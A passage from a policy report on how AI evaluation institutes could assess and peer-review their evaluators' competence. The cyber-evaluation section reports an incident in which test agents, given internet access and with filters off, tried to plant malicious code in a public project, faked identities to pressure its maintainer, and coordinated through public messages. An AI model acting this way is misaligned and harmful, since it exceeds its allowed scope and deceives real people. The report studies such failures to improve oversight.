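| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of AISI's total | 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety |
| Annual budget | About $80–90 million (estimate) | $10–15 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Recruitment in 2026 | Advertising posts in August | No team hiring at the end of September | 38 more people announced in July |

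The number of technical staff comes from AISI, but its budget is estimated from two press comparisons with the American centre. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding, which it puts at about $15 million including half of a two-year loan. This implies a little under $90 million for AISI.

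*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $11.0 million for the American centre and a request for $28.0 million in the next fiscal year. The $17.0 million difference equals the whole increase NIST requested for AI, so the 34 additional AI posts in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* are probably meant for the centre.

Politicians have questioned whether these resources are enough. Jay Obernolte, a member of Congress who wants to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Virkkunen gave the figures for the AI Office in reply to a question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. But none of the three bodies appears to have had a published audit of its staff's competence, and a budget figure does not provide the staffing plan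 that Requirement 18 calls for.

CAISI seems to lack staff more than ability. Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. In March, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that the centre was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there. By 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. The centre had also lost its director in July, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a reported plan to move three senior officials.

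The AI Office may have the opposite problem. It has more people, but fewer than a third of them worked on AI safety when Virkkunen gave her figures. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted 27 technology specialists from two recruitment rounds, in an office with well over 100 responsibilities. The office also needs other staff, such as lawyers, because it imposes fines. Only a comparison of its tasks with its staff's competences could show whether the mix is right.

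A full assessment would also cover pay. The 2024 IRRS team in Britain learned how far two regulators' salaries fell short of their competitors', and an AI institute would have to compare its salaries with those at AI companies. Recruitment faces other obstacles too. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures, and security clearances that can exclude experts who have not lived in Britain for long. CAISI employs only US citizens.

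### What a cyber evaluation demands

One of the main tasks of AISI and CAISSI is to find out whether a new model could carry out dangerous cyberattacks. A test that went wrong in July 2026 shows what this work requires. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on one of two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. Each model worked as an agent, choosing and carrying out many steps by itself. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

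In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed because a maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

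Designing such a test requires skill in experiments as well as in AI. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made it falsely appear to the agent that the challenge could only be solved by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. An evaluator therefore has to check that a task is solvable before drawing conclusions from how a model attempts it.

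The results are also easy to misread. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run out of 35, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. The rates are therefore about 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21% for Mythos 5. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The usual formulas would therefore overstate how precisely the test measured either rate. AISI avoided this mistake, and wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other conditions.

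Containing a test requires different skills. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, but nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. A single rating for "security" would hide the difference between AISI's ability to detect an incident and its ability to respond to one.

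AISI needed legal and communication skills after the incident. It had to work out who had been affected, notify GitHub (which hosted the software project), and help GitHub remove what the agents had left behind. It also had to explain publicly what had happened without exaggerating or downplaying the danger.

The incident does not prove that AISI's evaluators were incompetent. Open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in the field, and AISI found the problem through its own procedures. The account of the incident comes from AISI itself, which planned an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, but was still settling the review's scope.

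### An illustrative profile

The illustrative profile below applies the four-quadrant model to one task, evaluating a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) for dangerous cyber capability. The levels are invented, and no AI institute is known to use them.

| Quadrant | Competence | Level | What the evaluator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal | Law | Medium | Recognise what the developer's agreement and the law on computer misuse allow, and when to call a lawyer |
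| 2. Technical | Machine learning | High | Get the model's best performance, so that a failure reflects the model and not a poor set-up |
| 2. Technical | Security | High | Judge whether an attack is new and dangerous, and spot one in an agent's records |
| 2. Technical | Experimental design | High | Check that tasks are solvable and runs independent, and state how certain the result is |
| 3. Practices | Containment of tests | High | Limit in advance what an agent can reach, and stop it during a run |
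| 4. Personal | Reporting | Medium | Explain the result and its limits to the developer and to officials |

Containing an AI agent during an evaluation has no obvious place among the IAEA's 18 areas, so an institute would have to add it. A nuclear inspector is unlikely to cause an accident by inspecting a plant, but an AI evaluator runs the agent that may do the harm.

The levels depend on the institute's functions. At the AI Office, the same task would require a High level in law, because a company could challenge a fine by disputing the test behind it. Staff would have to preserve evidence and document each choice well enough for a court. At AISI and CAISSI, Medium is enough if a lawyer is available.

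Hardly anyone could meet a profile that requires High competence in four subjects. An institute would do better to write the profile for a team, with specialists in machine learning, security and measurement. Each specialist would still need at least Basic competence in the other subjects, because they cannot work entirely separately. In the July test, for example, someone had to recognise that an agent's strange internet traffic was an attack on a real project. The institute would also need a deputy for each subject that requires High competence.

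The centre can also borrow expertise. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions a task force through which experts from across the US government give feedback on evaluations. But the centre still has to be an intelligent customer. If a security expert from another department says a model's attack is harmless, someone at the centre must know enough to ask whether the test brought out the model's full capabilities.

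One competence profile would not cover all of an institute's work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making an anthrax weapon. This work takes some of the same machine learning skills as a cyber test, but the team also needs someone who can tell whether the instructions would work.

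### Testing people against the profile

SARCoN bases its technical levels on degrees and experience. These are a poor guide to the competence of AI evaluators, who have no agreed professional qualification. A doctorate in machine learning does not show that someone can contain an agent, and few people have long experience of doing so because capable agents are new.

Even the methods an examiner would test are unsettled. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments on the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

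Work samples would probably measure skill better than self-ratings, which have the weaknesses described earlier. AI institutes are well placed to use work samples because they can store a test and run it again, while a nuclear regulator can't restage a severe accident. An examiner could give evaluators a cyber test with a planted fault, such as a prompt that makes the task seem impossible, and see who finds it. Or the examiner could give them old records that contain 20 known out-of-scope actions and count how many each person finds. That score wouldn't depend on how people rate themselves.

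AISI may soon have data of this kind, because it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. If the audit finds many missed actions, the institute will know that its staff or their tools fell short. If it finds none, that will be reassuring only to the extent that the auditors are better than the original evaluators at spotting such actions.

An institute would have to keep replacing its work samples. Evaluators may learn the answers if the same records are reused, and someone who recognises misleading behaviour in an old model may miss it in a new one.

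Published work is a weaker substitute. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with their 2026 models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. This might reflect a difference in skill, but AISI also has far more staff and money, the companies choose what to publish, and CAISI may report some findings only in private.

Outsiders have little other evidence. NIST said in May that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The halt may have been partial, since NIST's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model released that month. Senator Ted Budd has asked for the decision to be reversed (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A reviewer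 without confidential access to the evaluations could count them but not judge their quality.

### Experts from the companies being tested

Much of the expertise in the profile is found at the companies whose models the institutes test. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Transformer reports that the American centre's head of AI safety is a former OpenAI researcher.

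The IAEA advises that new recruits from industry should not inspect a former employer. This advice is harder to follow in AI, because only a few companies make frontier models. If a team's only machine learning specialist came from OpenAI, the team would have no specialist to test OpenAI's models.

An assessment that measured only competence would rate a former employee of the tested company highly and miss the conflict of interest. Excluding people from industry would be worse, because the government would lose many of the people who know how frontier models behave. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. It would be more practical to record each evaluator's former employers and financial interests, and have a colleague who has not worked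 for the tested company check the results.

The institutes depend on companies for information as well as recruits. AISI is investigating the July incident with help from Anthropic and OpenAI, which know their own models best, so its staff must be able to tell when a company's answer is doubtful.

### How quickly the profile would go out of date

The three-year interval between SARCoN reviews is much too long for AI evaluators. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. A profile written a year earlier might reasonably have required only Medium competence in containment, and the staff could have fully met that profile on the morning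 of 28 July.

If an institute spent two years training someone to run today's tests, the tests might have changed completely by the time they finished. It would be safer to hire people with a strong grounding in machine learning or security and give them regular time to study new models.

The profile could well last longer than this suggests. Most of the remedies that AISI adopted after July use skills that engineers had before AI agents existed, such as restricting network access, monitoring activity as it happens, and checking that a task works as intended. AISI also credits standard good practice and human judgement with preventing the worst outcomes.

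An institute's functions change more slowly than the models it tests. The American centre has tested frontier models since the Biden administration created it, though its name and director have changed. Legal changes also tend to be announced in advance. The AI Act took effect in 2024 but did not let the Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, so the AI Office had two years to work out what legal competences it would need.

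The competence areas could therefore stay the same for years while the required levels and detailed items changed. An institute could reassess them at different speeds:

| Competence | When to reassess |
|---|---|
| Law and reporting | Every three years, and before the institute gains new powers |
| Experimental design | Every year |
| Machine learning, security and containment | Every six months, and before testing a model much more capable than the last |

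These intervals are a judgement, since nobody has tested how fast evaluators' skills go out of date. Repeating the assessments this often would not take much work. For the last row, a team of ten would need 30 ratings every six months, compared with 2,200 if everyone answered SARCoN's full 2015 questionnaire. The 2019 version of SARCoN sets no fixed interval, so its method would not need to change.

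AISI already takes a similar approach to internet access, which its staff must now justify for a test instead of granting by default. Before testing a new model, they could also confirm that someone on the team can recognise and stop the most harmful thing it might do.

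## Whether AI institutes could review one another's expertise

An AI institute that tests its own evaluators chooses the test and marks the answers itself. Experts from another country's institute could assess the evaluators more independently, much as visiting regulators review a host regulator in an IRRS mission, but nobody appears to have reviewed an AI institute this way yet. IRRS missions depend on six conditions: an agreed standard, a secretariat, qualified reviewers without conflicts of interest, access to confidential work, willing hosts and a follow-up. AI institutes met few of these conditions in late 2026, but they had a network through which they could meet more of them.

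### The network and its joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it a year later, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

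The network's members work on how to measure what AI systems can do. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and make results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members do not seem to have agreed on what an institute's staff must be able to do.

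They have also tested AI models together. The first exercise, in November 2024, was mainly a trial of the method. Experts from Britain, Singapore and the United States tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a document.

Singapore led the second exercise, and every member except the United States took part. The participants gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, as they describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They found that the models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. Both people and an AI model graded the answers, and the AI grader's reliability varied.

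In the third exercise, in 2025, the same nine members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* explains that the participants were more interested in problems of method than in the models' scores.

None of these exercises measured the evaluators' own expertise. Two institutes may get different success rates from the same model because one was less skilled at drawing out its abilities, or only because one allowed fewer attempts. They may also get the same rate because they made the same mistake.

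Testing laboratories address this problem through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends every laboratory a sample with known contents and checks their answers against those contents. The network could do the same with a model that the organiser has trained to hide a particular ability, or with agent records that contain known violations. The results would show which institutes had missed the hidden ability or the violations.

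The exercises may also help indirectly, by building trust. AI Safety Asia (2026), an organisation that works on AI governance, argues that testing models together builds enough trust for officials to call each other and compare evidence in a crisis. A host would need the same trust in its reviewers before showing them its mistakes.

### How many of the conditions AI institutes meet

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
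|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Guidance on evaluations, but none on staff |
| Secretariat | A coordinating country, but no known independent staff |
| Reviewers without conflicts | Enough for a small trial, too few for a regular service |
| Access to confidential work | Possible between close allies, within limits set by companies and the US government |
| Willing hosts | No known volunteer, though Britain and Canada plan closer cooperation |
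| Follow-up | None, but easy to arrange |

A standard for AI evaluators could be set without first settling how safe an AI model must be. Critics of international AI oversight point out that nobody has settled that question, while nuclear reviewers can draw on decades of agreed standards. But Requirement 18 asks each nuclear regulator to show that its staff match its work, without defining a safe reactor. An AI institute could be asked to show that its staff match its own work.

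Some existing standards would help. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to set competence requirements for everyone whose work affects its results and to monitor whether staff meet them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the competence of auditors who certify companies' management systems for AI. It is less useful here because someone can audit a company's procedures without knowing how to contain an AI agent.

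California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors. Enrolling does not show that an auditor is competent, but the register makes auditors easier to find and complaints about them easier to record.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026, is a more promising basis. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also call for "credible, competent and independent" outside evaluation, but do not define "competent". Four of the network's members signed: Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

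Reviewing one function that the institutes share, such as testing models for dangerous cyber capability, would answer another objection, which is that the institutes have different functions and a single standard for everything they do would be unfair to some of them. Japan's prime minister takes a similar view of cooperation. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), she wants more exchanges on assessing risk but thinks countries may monitor models in different ways.

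As the secretariat, the IAEA chooses the reviewers for an IRRS mission and keeps the process consistent. Britain coordinates the AI network but also runs one of its largest institutes, so if it took on this role it would be organising reviews of itself. The other members are not neutral either. NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

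A national accreditation body, which checks whether laboratories are competent, could organise a small trial instead. These bodies already have experience of peer review, because they evaluate one another under an international arrangement so that one country can accept test results from another.

A review does not take many people, which matters because few countries have AI evaluators to spare. If an institute with ten technical staff lent two of them for two weeks, it would lose four of the roughly 440 person-weeks they work in a year, or just under 1%. This would be a problem mainly if one of the two were its only security specialist, because the institute might have to postpone a test.

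Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, since many evaluators used to work for the companies whose models they test. Small institutes may also be reluctant to criticise large ones. After AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, the British technology secretary said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). That interest gives these countries a reason to lend AISI reviewers, but also a reason to soften their findings.

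**Access to confidential work.** An institute must protect the models that companies lend it, the content of its tests, and any intelligence its government shares with it. The AI Security Institute reports that the Canadian institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods openly but withhold details of tests involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. A reviewer who saw only the published version could not judge whether such a test was sound.

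The host may not control its own access to models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models, including from AISI, until it had judged them secure. The US lifted the block in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain therefore can't promise visitors that they will see its staff test the newest American models.

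Reviewers could still learn a lot from older models, public ones and invented records, none of which need to be secret. For real evaluations, the host could let reviewers with security clearances read the files on its premises. Britain and Canada could do this more easily than most countries, because they already share sensitive information as members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

A review needs a willing host, and no institute is known to have asked for a review. One reason to volunteer is that other countries might then accept the institute's test results, so companies would not have to repeat the same test for several governments. Britain and Canada plan to develop compatible AI security standards so that appropriate practices can be recognised more widely, according to a government statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). They are also exploring staff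 exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A review also needs a follow-up visit, which is the easiest condition to meet because the institutes can set its date before the first visit.

### Whether rivals would open their files

A review between the United States and China would be much harder. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

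The two presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards, Bessent highlighted an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on testing.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents rather than cooperate on technology. One of them, Paul Triolo, thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, possibly at existing AI safety institutions. He also thought it would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. Such staff would at least get to know their counterparts, but they would not examine each other's work.

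Rivals have occasionally gone further and let each other examine a regulator's work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. Experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, took part in the Joint Authorities Technical Review in 2019. They concluded that FAA staff had not known enough about a critical control system to assess it independently. They also recommended checking whether the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had enough experienced specialists.

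This peer review examined completed work and reached a conclusion about the expertise of the people who had done it. However, it took two disasters to prompt the review, and the files concerned a civil aircraft. Governments are likely to guard their tests for cyber and biological weapons much more closely. The US and Chinese institutes therefore seem unlikely to review each other soon, but allied institutes could review one another without waiting for them.

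AI companies have had similar difficulties. According to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models in 2026.

### Proposals for an international AI body

Many proposals for international oversight are more ambitious than peer review. In September 2026, the leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when AI reaches certain capabilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). But the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and sets no capability thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France,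 Japan and India were among the countries that had not signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

In October, around 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities and to keep a registry of incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

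The heads of AI companies have suggested American supervisory bodies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Companies would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards authority of their own (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

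All these bodies would mainly check companies and their models. An earlier proposal is closer to an IRRS mission because it would check governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggested an international organisation that would certify whether a country's regulation of AI met minimum standards. Other countries would restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed. This would give governments a strong incentive to be reviewed, but they would first have to agree on the standards and then be willing to enforce them.

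Such schemes face considerable political opposition. At the November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Critics of Hassabis's plan told TechCentral that it could leave Washington in control of the most powerful models. The plan also does not explain how an American body would make Chinese companies take part.

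Peer review of institutes avoids much of this opposition because it needs no treaty and regulates no company. It would also be worthwhile if some of the sceptics were right. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, but the Act can work only if the AI Office's staff can apply it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, blames recent incidents mainly on engineering failures. If he is right, it is even more important that evaluators know how to build a secure test.

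### Aviation: audits with scores

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how its member states oversee aviation safety. All 193 are subject to its audit programme. ICAO divides safety oversight into eight elements, one of which is qualified technical personnel.

Auditors work through several hundred standard questions, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. For example, if 80 questions on personnel apply to a state and it satisfies 52, it scores 65% for that element. The personnel questions include whether the authority has worked out how many inspectors it needs, set minimum qualifications for them and kept records of their training. Personnel has often been among the elements with the lowest average scores worldwide.

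ICAO publishes the scores. It also issues a warning, called a "significant safety concern", when a state creates an immediate risk, for instance by letting an airline keep operating without meeting minimum requirements. After ICAO auditors found serious problems in Thailand in 2015, several Asian countries restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded its own safety rating of Thailand. Thailand set up a new aviation authority, which re-examined the airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The audit clearly led to change, mainly because other governments could restrict flights.

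The scores are less informative about expertise. A state can get full marks for its training records even if its inspectors miss faults. The United States had scored well above the world average before the 737 MAX crashes, and only the special review of the aircraft's certification showed what FAA staff had not understood.

### Health: voluntary evaluations

The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluations resemble IRRS missions more closely. Since 2016, more than 100 countries have volunteered for a review of their preparedness for epidemics and other health emergencies. The host country assesses itself, and then a team of foreign experts visits for about a week. Together they agree on a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) for each of about 50 indicators, including several on the health workforce. The WHO generally publishes the report, and the country is expected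 to write an action plan.

Agreeing the scores with the host makes the host more likely to accept them, but it also lets the host bargain for better ones. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually large test of the scores, and Haider and colleagues (2020) found that they were not correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died of it.

The study covered only the early months, and countries that tested more people also recorded more deaths. Governments differed in how well they used their capacity. Even so, a high score was a poor predictor of what would happen in an emergency.

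| | IRRS | ICAO audits | WHO evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | By invitation | All member states | Voluntary |
| Result on staff | Written findings | Percentage score | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| Who decides | Review team | ICAO | Host and visiting team together |
| Tests of staff's work | None in the standard procedure | None in the standard procedure | None in the standard procedure, though hosts may describe past exercises |

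AI institutes would do better to copy ICAO's practice of publishing results than its overall percentage score. With only about ten institutes, a score would quickly become a ranking, and managers would concentrate on whatever raised it most easily. Publishing what the evaluators were asked to do and how many problems they found would be more useful.

### A pilot with three institutes

Britain, Canada and Singapore would be a suitable group for a first trial. Britain and Canada already plan to explore staff exchanges, and Singapore has led two of the network's joint tests. Singapore is also outside the Five Eyes, so its participation would show how much reviewers can learn without seeing secret files. None of the three has announced plans for such a trial.

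They would review only the testing of models for dangerous cyber capability. Before the first visit, they would publish a short standard, with a date for its revision. It could consist of five requirements:

- The institute lists the competences that each test needs and names the people who have them.
- At least two people can do each part of the work that needs a high level of competence.
- Someone checks that the tasks are solvable before the test begins.
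- Someone watches the test as it runs and can stop it.
- The report explains how certain the result is.

Each institute would host four reviewers for a week, two from each of the other two institutes. An assessor from an accreditation body would lead them, to keep the institutes from bargaining with one another. If each reviewer also needed a week to prepare and write, each institute would lend eight person-weeks for the first round. Return visits of the same length with half as many reviewers would raise each institute's total to 12 person-weeks, or 36 for all three.

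The main difference from an IRRS mission would be a work sample. Reviewers would give the host's team 30 invented records of AI agents attempting a cyber task. In 12 of them, the agent would do something outside the limits of its test, such as creating a fake identity, and the other 18 would contain no violations. The team would have a day to find the violations. The reviewers would complete the same exercise beforehand with a different set of records, to show that they are qualified to judge the team's results.

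Suppose the standard requires a team to find at least 10 of the 12. If a team has the same chance of spotting each violation, independently of the others, its chance of passing is as follows:

| Share of violations the team usually finds | Chance of finding at least 10 of 12 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% |

The test would separate a poor team from a very good one, but not a team that finds 80% of violations from one that finds 90%. Reviewers should also count how many clean records the team wrongly flags, since a team could find every violation by flagging every record.

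The reviewers would also have the team run a test with a planted fault, to see whether anyone notices the fault. Interviews and past reports would cover the parts of the standard that the samples miss, such as whether each specialist has a deputy.

The public summary would give the results of the work samples, the findings and the host's response. The host could remove details that would help an attacker, but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to promote international standards, so the summaries would have an audience if the visits took place in the first half of that year.

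A year after each visit, two of the original reviewers would return with a new set of records. To keep the difficulty similar, they could write all the records at the start and divide them at random. A rise from 6 to 10 violations found would be encouraging, but with only 12 in each set, it could still be luck. The reviewers would also check whether the institute had done what it promised, such as training a second person to stop a test.

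### What would count as failure

The pilot is meant to find weaknesses, so a poor result for one institute would not mean that the pilot had failed. The three institutes should agree in advance on what would count as failure, because afterwards they would all have an interest in calling the pilot a success.

The first sign of failure would be that three friendly institutes could not agree on a standard of five requirements for one kind of test within six months. A larger group would then have little chance of agreeing. The pilot would also have failed if a host refused to let its staff take the work samples or blocked publication of the results.

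The reviewers' own judgement needs testing too. Before each visit, the host's managers could give the accreditation body a sealed list of the weaknesses they already know about. It would be reasonable to fail reviewers who found fewer than half of these, such as three out of eight, because they would have missed most of what the managers could have told them. Reviewers who found all eight but nothing else would have shown skill, but the host would have learned little.

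The four reviewers could also split into two pairs and separately classify each of the same ten observations as a recommendation, a suggestion or neither. Pairs choosing at random would agree on about three. If they agreed on fewer than seven, the review's result would depend too much on who was on the team.

The last test would be the return visit a year later. If none of the hosts had corrected an important weakness by then, the reviews would have produced information without leading to improvement, and the institutes should find out why before extending the scheme.
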